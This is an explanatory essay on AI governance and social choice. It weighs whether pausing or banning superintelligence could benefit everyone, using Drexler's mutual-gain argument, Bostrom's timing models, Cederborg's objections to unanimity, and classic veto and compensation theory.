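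*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI developers as caught in a collective action problem. Each developer might prefer that everyone stop trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, but stopping alone would mostly hand the lead to a rival. Some of the people racing to build it say that it is very dangerous, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

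Self-interest is sometimes enough to stop a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. Each does best to pause if the risk of catastrophe is above its own threshold, which depends on the gap in capability between them. A state that is likely to win but fears catastrophe may therefore pause. If the risk is below both thresholds, each state fears its rival more than it fears catastrophe, and they race even if both expect the race to end in ruin. The model uses a 15 per cent risk, based on surveys in which roughly 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Those answers don't imply any particular figure, so the 15 per cent is best treated as an illustration. But if the risk is in fact below both thresholds, nearly everyone could want the race to stop and still need a treaty to stop it.

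### Does it matter that people disagree about values?

People disagree about religion, politics and what a good future would look like, which seems to make it hard to find an AI policy that benefits them all. Yudkowsky and Soares think this disagreement is irrelevant for now. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the argument roughly as follows:

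1. Nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any particular goal.
2. Building one soon would therefore kill everyone, whatever values its builders hold.
3. Almost everyone agrees that this would be bad.
4. So people can support an international ban without agreeing on what a superintelligence should eventually do, or on whether anyone should ever build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that debating what to do with a superintelligence makes it look like a prize, which encourages countries to race for it. They still favour CEV for all living humans as a possible answer later, but they don't want a campaign for survival to depend on it.

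The argument is about what people have reason to want, not how they answer polls on a pause. People who believe step 2 share an interest in a ban, apart from the few who would object to any outcome. However, many people think a catastrophe is possible but far from certain, and whether they have reason to want a ban depends partly on their values.

A little algebra makes this clearer. Let p be the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone, V the value a person places on a successful launch, and L the value they place on life without it, with death counting as zero. Building it is better for that person if

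(1 − p) × V > L.

If p is 99 per cent, a successful launch must be worth more than 100 times life without it, and few people would think so. If p is 10 per cent, it need only be worth about 1.11 times life without it. Someone who expects AI to cure his illness could then favour building it, while someone who expects it to destroy her way of life could oppose it. The page's conclusion depends heavily on its high estimate of p.

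Even people who agree on a ban could disagree about who should enforce it and when to lift it. A country that leads in AI would give up more under a ban than one with no AI industry, although both want to survive.

### Drexler's case for mutual gain

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could make such conflicts of interest much less severe. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he coined the term "Paretotopian" for futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer. His argument starts with two parties, A and B, who each hold half a unit of resources.

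1. If the total is fixed, whatever A gains, B loses.
2. If the total grows by 50 per cent, both can gain, but they still have a lot to fight over. An equal split gives each 0.75 units. If A takes 90 per cent instead, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, which is less than B started with.
3. If the total grows 1,000-fold, B is far better off even when A takes 90 per cent, because B then has 100 units.
4. Extra resources matter less to people who already have a lot. Drexler represents this with a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase is worth the same amount.
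5. An attempt to take nearly everything risks a conflict that could cost A more than it would gain. Each party therefore does better to seek a division that the others consider reasonably fair.

Gains in the table are in log<sub>10</sub> units, so a gain of one unit means ten times as many resources. The last column shows the minimum chance of success that would make it worthwhile for A to try to seize 90 per cent, assuming that A keeps its original half unit if it fails.

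| Growth in resources | Each party's gain if they split equally | A's gain from seizing 90% | B's change if A seizes 90% | Chance of success A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.18 | 0.43 | −0.52 | 41% |
| 1,000-fold | 3.00 | 3.26 | +2.30 | 92% |

With 1,000-fold growth, A gains 3 units by keeping half and only about 0.26 more by seizing 90 per cent. Risking the 3 units for the extra 0.26 would be foolish unless success were nearly certain.

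However, seizing 90 per cent instead of 50 per cent adds the same 0.26 units in both rows, because the advantage of a larger share on a logarithmic scale doesn't depend on the total. The rows differ in how much A could lose by fighting. If A could seize the resources without risk, or had already secured the growth, it would have just as much reason to be greedy as before.

In the later essay version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that the logarithmic scale isn't quite realistic. It implies that going from $100 million to $200 million a year is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, but most people would care much more about the second. If so, the temptation to grab more shrinks as people become rich.

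He also says that the argument requires decision-makers to face, in effect, one enormous step. If the 1,000-fold growth came as ten separate doublings, a party that kept its half would gain only 0.30 units from each, and seizing 90 per cent would still add 0.26. A would then need only a 54 per cent chance of success at each doubling. At the 3.5 per cent annual growth that Drexler gives as typical of the world economy, 1,000-fold growth would take about 200 years, so his argument works only if AI makes growth much faster and people expect this.

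### Goods that don't grow

Some things people want stay scarce however rich the world becomes. Only one country can be the most powerful, and only half the population can be above the median in status. Drexler responds that people could keep their relative positions while everyone's absolute position improves. In his deliberately extravagant example, billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people have orbital spacecraft.

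This might satisfy people who want to keep their present rank, but it does little for those who want to rise. A country that has spent decades trying to overtake its rival may not accept permanent second place, even with great wealth.

Power over others is a harder case, and Drexler concedes that the value people place on it remains a problem. Suppose A values dominating B as much as having ten times the resources, which is one extra unit on the logarithmic scale. Seizing 90 per cent of the 1,000-fold total is then worth 4.26 units instead of 3.26, and the chance of success A needs falls from 92 to 70 per cent. If A can then interfere in B's affairs at will, B also loses something that its 100 units of resources can't replace.

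Drexler hopes better defensive technology will let weaker parties live safely beside stronger ones. He says this is technically possible but gives little detail in either the talk or the essay. If he is right, making weaker countries secure may do more for mutual benefit than making them richer, because wealth is worth less to people who can't protect it.

### Bostrom's argument for moving soon

Drexler's argument concerns how people would divide the benefits of AI. Safety interventions also affect when those benefits arrive, and some people will die if they have to wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

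His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, superintelligence would develop medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

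which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Raising everyone's life expectancy is a strange kind of universal benefit, because the launch could do so while carrying a 96 per cent risk of killing everyone. Bostrom notes that x, the risk, could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, certain death for 96 per cent of people and 1,400 years of life for the rest would count as an improvement. A rights-based account of benefit would rule this out.

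In Bostrom's more detailed models, people choose when to launch. Safety research reduces the risk each year, but people continue to die during the delay. The table shows the best delay if research reduces the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
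| Future years count 3% less per year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years |
| People are mildly averse to risk | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the last row, with an initial risk of 20 per cent, people would launch when the risk was still about 18 per cent. Bostrom takes his figure for risk aversion from research in health economics, but it seems low because, taken alone, it implies that a person would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 2.6 times their remaining lifespan, which many people would refuse.

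Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence than other people do. He adds that policymakers who give priority to the worst-off should therefore want it sooner than his average figures suggest.

### When does a year's delay help?

A simpler case shows where the line between winners and losers falls. Suppose someone cares only about living to see a safe launch. Launching today carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and a year of further safety work would reduce this to 9 per cent. Let q be the person's chance of dying from other causes during that year. Their chance of living to see a safe launch is

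- 0.90 if the launch happens today;
- (1 − q) × 0.91 if it happens in a year.

The delay helps them only if (1 − q) × 0.91 > 0.90, which means that q must be below about 1.1 per cent.

The yearly risk of death at age 20 is about 0.12 per cent for men and 0.04 per cent for women, according to the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. At 80, it is 5.6 per cent for men and 4.1 per cent for women. Waiting would therefore raise a typical 20-year-old man's chance from 90 to 90.9 per cent, but lower a typical 80-year-old man's to 85.9 per cent.

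Young adults elsewhere would mostly gain too. Worldwide, 6.1 in every 1,000 people who reach 20 die before 25, or about 0.12 per cent a year, according to *Global, regional, and national levels and trends in older child, adolescent, and youth (5-24 years) all cause mortality*. In West and Central Africa, the figure is about 0.23 per cent a year, still far below 1.1 per cent.

How many people lose depends mainly on how much safety the delay buys:

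| Effect of a one-year delay | Yearly risk of death above which a person loses | Adults who lose, at US death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls from 10% to 9.9% | 0.11% | Men from 19, women from 34 |
| Risk falls from 10% to 9% | 1.1% | Men from 60, women from 67 |
| Risk falls from 10% to 5% | 5.3% | Men from 80, women from 83 |

By this measure, a pause could therefore harm most adults if safety research makes little progress during it, while a productive pause harms only the very old and the seriously ill.

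Longer delays do more harm because the risk of death accumulates and rises with age. The ten-year halt in the earlier example reduced the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent. To gain from it, a person needs at least a 93.75 per cent chance of surviving the ten years. At US death rates, a typical man of 40 has that chance, but a typical man of 50 doesn't.

Bostrom's models also spread the average person's 40 remaining years evenly, which gives everyone a constant yearly risk of death of about 2.5 per cent, roughly that of a 71-year-old American man. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or only 0.8 per cent of the people alive. For the one-year delay that cuts the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, Bostrom's formula favours launching at once. At the actual death rate, however, the delay would slightly raise the share of living people who could expect to see a safe launch,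 from 90 to about 90.3 per cent. So Bostrom seems to exaggerate the harm of short delays, though less so for delays of several decades, in which today's young people would grow old.

The people who decide when to launch may not be typical either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. A head of state in his seventies who acted only for himself would have reason to launch sooner than most of his citizens would like.

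### What these calculations leave out

The one-year example assumes that the person gets nothing from the years before the launch and can benefit from superintelligence as soon as it exists. Both assumptions may exaggerate how impatient old people are for a launch. An 80-year-old American man can expect to live about 8.5 more years. If new medicine would reach him too late, a launch today would give him no extra life and a 10 per cent chance of losing the years he has left, so he would gain from the delay. Bostrom points out that medical innovations from less advanced AI would take time to pass clinical trials and reach people around the world. Superintelligence might speed this up, but nobody knows by how much.

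Most people also care about others. A grandmother might accept a worse chance for herself if it improved her grandchildren's chances. Bostrom replies that the young care about their parents and grandparents too, so these concerns might roughly cancel out. This seems plausible for living relatives, but his analysis excludes people not yet born. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that he himself cares about future generations and that most people's preferences differ greatly from what Bostrom assumes. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to banning it.

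A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they might have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and nobody would be alive today. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. That is a fair defence of studying the view. The objection still matters if politicians treat his results as advice, though Bostrom says the results don't support any particular policy by themselves.

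A real delay might also fail to reduce the risk as planned. Bostrom worries that developers could move their work to less cooperative states, that a temporary pause could become permanent, and that hardware could keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden and dangerous jump in capability when it ended. If any of these increased the risk of catastrophe, the delay could harm the 20-year-old as well.

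### Interventions with few losers

Measures that reduce the risk without delaying the launch avoid the conflict between young and old. If better safety research cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent by the same launch date, everyone's chance of seeing a safe launch would rise by one percentage point, whatever their age. Somebody must pay for the research, but a small tax spread over billions of people would probably cost each of them much less than the extra safety was worth. Funding research therefore comes closer to benefiting everyone than a halt does.

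A short pause once a superintelligence was ready but not yet in wide use might also have few losers. Bostrom suggests that safety research would advance fastest at that stage, because researchers could finally study the actual system. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, so a starting risk of 10 per cent would drop to about 7 per cent.

On these figures, even a typical 80-year-old man would gain from a 3.6-month pause. He has about a 1.7 per cent chance of dying while he waits, but his chance of seeing a safe launch rises from 90 to about 91.4 per cent. At US death rates, the only people who would lose are men aged about 87 or older, women aged about 89 or older, and younger people who are seriously ill. This result depends on the 70 per cent rate, which is Bostrom's assumption. If research were no faster than in the earlier example, a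 pause of any length would harm the typical 80-year-old.

Safety tests help people decide how long to wait. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, but tests give some evidence. People launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Adjusting the delay this way did better than a fixed delay in all eight scenarios he considered, though the improvement was at most 3.6 per cent. The tests in his model are infrequent and imprecise, so better ones might help more. Tests help only if developers are willing to postpone a launch when one goes badly.

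### Could the winners repay the losers?

Most large policies harm somebody, so a rule against any losses would forbid most of them. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a less demanding test. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, in its usual form, if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

Suppose AI raises incomes in the countries that build it by $10 trillion a year but costs poorer countries $500 billion a year in lost exports, such as call-centre work. This change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the winners could fully repay the losers with 5 per cent of their gains. But the test doesn't require the winners to pay anything, and if they don't, a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job is worse off. The test identifies changes that *could* become Pareto improvements, which is useful to know before negotiating a treaty,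 but passing it isn't evidence that nearly everyone benefits.

Some losses also can't be compensated. A man who dies during a halt can't be paid afterwards, and if he expected superintelligence to give him centuries of life, perhaps no advance payment would be enough.

In 1941, another economist, Tibor Scitovsky, found a logical problem with the test. A change can pass it, and then the reverse change can pass it too. In a simple example, a rich country and a poor country use only AI chips and medicine, and a pause in AI development moves some production from chips to medicine. Each country would rather have one shipment of each than two of the same kind.

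| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 shipments of chips | 1 shipment of medicine |
| Pause | 1 shipment of chips | 2 shipments of medicine |

Moving from the race to the pause passes the test because the poor country could give its extra medicine to the rich one. The rich country would then have one shipment of each and be better off than in the race, while the poor country would be no worse off. But moving back also passes, because the rich country could give its extra chips to the poor one, which would then be better off than during the pause. So whichever policy the countries start with, switching to the other passes the test.

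Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. In this example, neither policy would qualify. The countries could settle the matter by agreeing on an actual transfer, since either policy can benefit both of them if the right shipment is made.

The same applies to sharing AI's gains with poor countries. With 1,000-fold growth, even a tiny share could make everyone in those countries much richer, but those who control the AI would have to hand it over. They have more reason to promise this while they still need other countries to cooperate than to pay once they don't, so the agreement would have to be hard to break. The money would also have to reach individuals, since the worker in Manila gains nothing if a corrupt minister keeps it.

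Poor countries may also need compensation for a delay. The age-adjusted death rate in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023 was about 2.6 times that of high-income countries, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries and territories*. So although the region's population is younger, people there tend to be more likely to die during the delay than people of the same age in high-income countries.

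Governments that wanted a halt could reduce this loss by paying for medicine that already exists. For someone with a 1.3 per cent yearly risk of death, a one-year delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent would lower the chance of living to see a safe launch from 90 to 89.8 per cent. If better health care reduced their yearly risk to 1 per cent during the delay, that chance would rise to 90.1 per cent, so the delay and the care together would leave them slightly better off than no delay. The same care would not be nearly enough for a man of eighty, whose yearly risk would have to fall from 5.6 to 1.1 per cent for him to break even.

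## Why can all humans not agree unanimously?

An intervention that benefited every living person would still probably meet some objections, for at least four reasons: there are a great many people, some of them want opposite things, others would withhold agreement to get a better deal, and even well-meaning people weigh values such as safety and liberty differently. Solving one problem may do nothing about the others. For example, payment can win over someone who is holding out for money, but not someone who objects on principle.

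### Eight billion chances to object

Suppose each of the 8.3 billion people now alive has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to an intervention, independently of everyone else. That would make them extraordinarily agreeable, since a 20-year-old American woman is about as likely to die in the next minute. The chance that everybody agrees is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)<sup>8,300,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−8.3</sup> ≈ 0.00025,

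or about 1 in 4,000. On average, about eight people would object. Unanimity would have an even chance only if each person's chance of objecting were about 1 in 12 billion.

Unanimous agreement is less likely in larger groups. If each of 12 jurors independently has a 1 per cent chance of dissenting, they all agree 89 per cent of the time. With the same chance of dissent per person, a village of 500 people agrees unanimously less than 1 per cent of the time.

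This result depends heavily on the assumption that people answer independently, which lets us multiply their individual chances of agreeing. But people share families, religions and sources of news, so their answers are related. Suppose humanity consisted of 8.3 million groups of 1,000, and everyone in a group always gave the same answer. If each group had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance of unanimity would rise from 1 in 4,000 to about 99 per cent.

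However, a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting is far too low for real people. If each group had a one-in-a-million chance of objecting, the chance of unanimity would be back to 1 in 4,000. More than one person in a million would presumably object just because they misunderstood the question. When governments have claimed unanimous support from millions of voters, as North Korea did in 1962 and Iraq in 2002, fear or fraud is a more likely explanation than agreement.

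Counting silence as consent would make unanimity somewhat easier to reach. For some European Union decisions that need unanimity, a member state can abstain without blocking the decision. Under a similar rule for all humans, people who don't care and children too young to understand the question wouldn't prevent agreement, but anyone who objected still would.

### Directly opposed values

The calculation treats objections as rare chance events. But if one person's approval guarantees another's objection, unanimity is impossible, even in a group of two.

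Thomas Cederborg, a researcher who studies which goals it would be safe to give a powerful AI, used this point against a proposal by David Dalrymple, who is better known online as davidad. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple says that anyone planning to use AI to change the world's course has an ethical duty to come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. In the discussion that followed, he explained that an AI would choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. Cederborg replied that there wouldn't be any. His argument goes roughly as follows:

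1. Bob believes that a powerful AI would have a duty to punish heretics. He thinks that a world whose fate depends on an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world with no such AI.
2. Bob considers Dave a heretic. Dave would rather have no powerful AI than one that punishes him.
3. Any powerful AI will either punish Dave or leave him unpunished.
4. If it punishes him, Dave is worse off by his own ranking. If it doesn't, Bob is worse off by his.
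5. So no powerful AI is a Pareto improvement over having none.

Greater intelligence wouldn't help the AI find a permitted option, because none exists.

Cederborg builds Bob from common moral attitudes. Many people think someone is a bad person if they see a terrible crime and don't call the police when they safely could. Many think wrongdoers deserve punishment, and many care who holds power even when it makes no difference to their own lives. Bob combines these attitudes and applies them to an AI. Few people may go as far as he does, but one such person is enough to prevent unanimous agreement.

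The argument also holds when nobody wishes anyone harm. In another of Cederborg's examples, Intef and Ahmose follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once took the stones of an old temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed too. Intef thinks that anyone with the power to do so must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, while Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no powerful AI than one that failed in this duty. Almost everyone else would be happy with either temple, but the same stones can't be used in both.

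### Can cake solve the problem?

One reader of Cederborg's argument replied that people like Bob can usually be persuaded to trade. The reader imagined nine heretics and one fanatic, who each have one cake, and a button that makes up to twenty more. Each heretic wants cake and doesn't want to be tortured. The fanatic wants cake too, but he also wants the heretics to suffer, and he dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he enjoys getting one himself.

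An equal split gives everyone two new cakes. The fanatic gains two units from his own cakes but loses one for each of the heretics' eighteen, so he ends up 16 units worse off and refuses. If he instead gets eleven cakes and each of the nine heretics gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 units, each heretic gains one, and nobody gets tortured. This split is a Pareto improvement, so the set of permitted options isn't empty.

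The reader admitted that the split isn't especially fair, and it becomes less fair if the fanatic is more hateful. The table shows the most cakes the heretics can receive without making the fanatic worse off.

| How much he minds a heretic getting a cake, measured in cakes of his own | Fewest cakes he accepts | Most cakes the nine heretics can share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 9 | 18 | 2 |
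| 19 | 19 | 1 |

A veto therefore rewards people for hating others. Cederborg expects a similar problem if the rule is changed until some option qualifies. The result would depend mostly on people who are almost impossible to bribe, and they might demand that others live a certain way rather than ask for more for themselves.

Cederborg's main reply is that no compensation would get some people to agree. Bob minds living under an AI he considers unethical more than he minds heretics having cake, and no amount of cake makes up for that. The reader suggested that the AI could make the cakes and then dismantle itself. But Bob may care about how the outcome came about as well as the outcome itself, and an AI he considers unethical would still have decided the world's fate.

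Drexler's argument for sharing the gains from enormous growth therefore doesn't work for Bob, whether the economy grows by 50 per cent or 1,000-fold.

### Would Bob change his mind?

The same reader suggested that Bob might drop his demand if he learned more and reflected longer, and that his view might turn out to be inconsistent or rest on false beliefs about religion. Cederborg replied that learning facts need not change a person's basic values. More importantly, reflection would have to change everyone like Bob.

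Suppose one person in a million, or 8,300 people, starts with a view like Bob's, and reflection has a 99.9 per cent chance of changing each person's mind, independently of the others. On average, about eight people would still object, and the chance that nobody would is again about 1 in 4,000. So reflection could greatly reduce disagreement and still almost never produce unanimity.

The reader then suggested other ways around Bob's objection, such as having the AI build a successor that couldn't punish anyone and so had no duty to. Bob would probably see this as an excuse, as we would if a policeman handcuffed himself to a lamp-post to avoid chasing a murderer. The reader at one point put the chance that objections like Bob's leave no Pareto improvements at about 20 per cent, but later accepted that Cederborg was right if the baseline is a world without superintelligence.

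A different baseline might still help. If the AI already exists but does nothing, Bob can't object that a proposed action requires an AI to exist. Cederborg answered with a second Bob, who tolerates the idle AI because he doesn't think it is in charge of anything, but would object as soon as it acted without punishing Dave. The reader found this Bob less convincing than the first, which seems fair, but one such person among billions would be enough to prevent unanimity.

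Cederborg also considers a baseline that nobody would choose, in which an AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire. Two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, can't bear any improvement in the life of a heretic, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Relieving even one person's pain would therefore make Gregg or Jeff worse off by his own ranking. A rule that forbids relieving this pain is clearly a bad rule for deciding what to do, and it seems strange to blame the lack of a better baseline for that.

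### Should preferences about other people count?

A more promising answer is to ignore Bob's preference about Dave, the kind that Gabriel warned against counting automatically. The reader proposed either removing such preferences from the idealised versions of people whom the AI consults or disregarding them when checking whether anyone is worse off. Bob could then object to Dave cracking his knuckles because he dislikes the noise, but not because Dave enjoys it.

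Cederborg points out that economists tacitly ignore some people's preferences when they call a tax reform a Pareto improvement. They don't check, for example, whether the reform upsets people who want heretics to burn in hell. This omission does little harm in a debate about taxes, where such people rarely raise the point and have no veto. It matters more if an AI consults everyone and gives each person an absolute veto.

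Spiteful wishes may also be fairly common. The reader cited figures suggesting that over 16 per cent of people agree that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with such a statement has no consequences, and most of these people would presumably not act on it. But a rule that excluded spite would probably exclude some wishes of a great many people, not just those of a few fanatics.

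Cederborg doubts that any list of excluded preferences could be complete. For example, Bob can say that he objects to an unethical AI and has no particular wish to see Dave suffer, and Intef and Ahmose care about stones. Cederborg would rather give each person special influence over whether an AI adopts preferences about that person, so that Dave would have a say in whether the AI adopts a preference for punishing him. This idea grew out of his criticism of parliamentary versions of CEV, in which delegates bargain on behalf of everyone. He admits that it is underspecified and wouldn't be enough to make an AI safe.

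Excluding some preferences seems reasonable if the question is who benefits. Bob can be healthy, rich and free while Dave goes unpunished, so his welfare doesn't suffer. But if the question is who agrees, Bob still says no, even if his reasons are excluded. Excluding them replaces the need for his agreement with somebody else's judgement about which of his objections are legitimate.

### Wicksell's case for a veto

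A person may also reject something they want. To see why, it helps to start with the best argument for giving everyone a veto, which the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell published in 1896. He wanted parliaments to vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and to require nearly unanimous approval.

Suppose three countries could build an institute to test dangerous AI systems for $90 million. It is worth $80 million to country A, $40 million to B and $10 million to C, or $130 million altogether. If each pays $30 million, C loses $20 million and objects. But they can divide the cost differently:

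| | Value of the institute | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $80 million | $55 million | $25 million |
| Country B | $40 million | $28 million | $12 million |
| Country C | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |

All three now gain. Whenever a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost leaves everyone better off. If nobody can find such a division, the project probably isn't worthwhile. A majority vote, however, can approve a project that costs more than it is worth. Suppose another institute also costs $90 million but is worth $35 million each to A and B and nothing to C. If the cost is split equally, A and B can outvote C and gain $5 million each, while C loses $30 million.

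A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if its winners could compensate its losers, even if they never do. If the losers can veto the policy, the winners must actually compensate them. This is attractive for AI policy because countries that gain from AI would have to pay those that lose.

### Holding out for a better deal

But nobody can see what the institute is worth to C. C's government may say the institute is worth nothing to it and refuse to pay. It could even demand $25 million for its approval, since A and B would still gain $5 million between them after paying for everything. C would then be a holdout, someone whose refusal blocks a decision, motivated by money rather than conviction.

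B can do the same. If B and C both claim that the institute is worthless to them and refuse to pay, A would have to pay $90 million for something worth $80 million to it, so there would be no institute, although all three countries want one.

Holdouts become a bigger problem as the number of people grows. In the earlier example of a developer who could reduce the risk of extinction for $1 billion, each of eight billion people valued the reduction at $100. If one person in a hundred demanded $10,000 for their approval, the demands would total $800 billion, the whole value of the reduction. Each holdout might reasonably think the world could afford their $10,000.

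James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two American economists who admired Wicksell, built this problem into a theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They consider a group of N people in which K must agree before it acts, and ask what each rule costs a member of the group. There are two costs:

- *External costs* come from decisions that others make against the member's wishes. They are highest when any one person can act for the group, fall as K rises, and reach zero when K equals N, because everyone then has a veto.
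- *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. They rise with K, and rise steeply near unanimity, where each remaining person has more reason to bargain hard.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. In the table, N is 100, and the costs are invented.

| People who must agree | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
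| 51 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| 75 | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| 99 | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Different figures would favour a different number, but agreement becomes so much harder to reach near unanimity that requiring it is a poor choice for most decisions. Buchanan and Tullock still argue that people writing a constitution, who don't know which side of later disputes they will be on, could unanimously choose a less demanding rule for those disputes. Each would accept losing sometimes in return for a group that can act. This may describe a small club quite well, but if all humans had to agree on the constitution, Bob could veto that too.

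### The default wins

Buchanan and Tullock's first curve reaches zero at unanimity only if inaction harms nobody. The British philosopher Brian Barry and the American political scientist Douglas Rae both criticized this assumption.

Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) describes a railway compartment with five passengers and no sign to tell them whether they may smoke. Some want to smoke and others hate it. If smoking requires everyone's agreement, one non-smoker can prevent it, but if a ban requires everyone's agreement, one smoker can block the ban and smoke. Everyone has a veto under both rules, but it only helps those who prefer what happens when there is no agreement.

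Rae asked in 1969 which rule someone should choose if they wanted to be on the losing side as rarely as possible. A person loses when a proposal they oppose passes or when one they support fails. Suppose each of Barry's five passengers is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Under unanimity, a passenger never has to put up with a change they oppose. But half the time they support the proposal, and then it fails unless the other four also support it, which has a chance of 1 in 16. They therefore lose

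½ × 15/16 ≈ 47 per cent

of the time. Under majority rule, they lose only about 31 per cent of the time. Rae showed that no other rule does better under these assumptions.

Majority rule and unanimity perform almost equally badly in very large groups with evenly divided opinions. They differ much more when most people want a change. If 90 per cent of people support a safety law, majority rule disappoints the 10 per cent who don't, while requiring unanimity disappoints the 90 per cent who do.

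Rae's comparison has a serious weakness because it counts each disappointment equally, even though being outvoted about whether to risk your life is worse than being outvoted about smoking on a train. Unanimity can be a good rule when acting wrongly would be much worse than wrongly failing to act. American juries must be unanimous to convict in serious criminal cases, so one doubtful juror can prevent a conviction. Many people accept this because they think it is worse to imprison an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

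With AI, it isn't obvious which mistake a unanimity rule should guard against. If everyone must agree to stop the race to superintelligence, a single developer can keep it going. Requiring unanimity to launch a superintelligence instead lets a single opponent prevent it, which is why Häggström accepted that such a rule would amount to a ban. The principle that everyone must agree because everyone is affected therefore doesn't settle whether to allow the race or ban superintelligence.

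The default can also change before anyone votes. If stopping a project required everyone's consent, a developer would benefit from starting a dangerous one first and asking permission to continue later. Wicksell saw a version of this problem in taxation. He recognised that fair taxation presupposes a fair distribution of property, and thought it unrealistic to make correcting unjust privileges depend on the consent of the people who enjoy them.

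### Values with no common measure

People can disagree even when nobody is spiteful or bargaining for advantage. Suppose governments are considering a law that would make AI companies scan private conversations for attempts to build biological weapons. Two citizens agree about how many lives the law would save and how much privacy people would lose. Both care about safety and privacy, but one supports the law and the other opposes it.

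The philosopher Isaiah Berlin would not assume that either of them had made a mistake. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) summarises his view that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy often cannot be ranked on a single scale, and that some conflicts between them cannot be resolved without sacrificing something important. On this view, there are no right weights for us to discover.

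If Berlin is right, the two citizens might never agree, even with more information. Compensation may not help either. Suppose a woman can't decide whether the scanning law is better or worse than no law. If she thought them exactly equal in value, an extra $10 would decide it. But she may find that neither $10 nor $100 makes a difference, because she doesn't think money, privacy and lives can be traded at a fixed rate. Wicksell's method is then hard to use, because it is hard to find a payment that makes up for what she would lose.

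Spizzirri uses Berlin's view to argue that no single utility function, which ranks all outcomes by giving each a number, can completely represent human values. An AI could keep several goals separate and discard only options that are worse than another on every goal. But to act, it must eventually weigh the goals against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. Governments face much the same choice when they vote on the scanning law.

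Many philosophers reject Berlin's view. A utilitarian would say that privacy and safety both matter because they affect well-being, which provides a common measure. But the utilitarian and the pluralist still disagree, so unanimity fails whichever is right. People who accept a common measure can also disagree about how to use it.

Even on Berlin's view, one option can be better than another on all the values at stake, though such options may be rare. If an intervention were equally likely to help or harm each of five values, independently, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of helping all five. Preventing extinction is one of the better candidates for such an option, because liberty, equality, justice and mercy all require living people. People start to disagree again when preventing it requires a particular law, which may reduce privacy or liberty.

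### Pleasing almost everyone

In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagines a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. They want different things, so the robot can't always please all of them. Miller argues that the same conflicts of interest exist within companies, armies, religions and nations, and that aligning an AI with "humans in general" therefore seems impossible.

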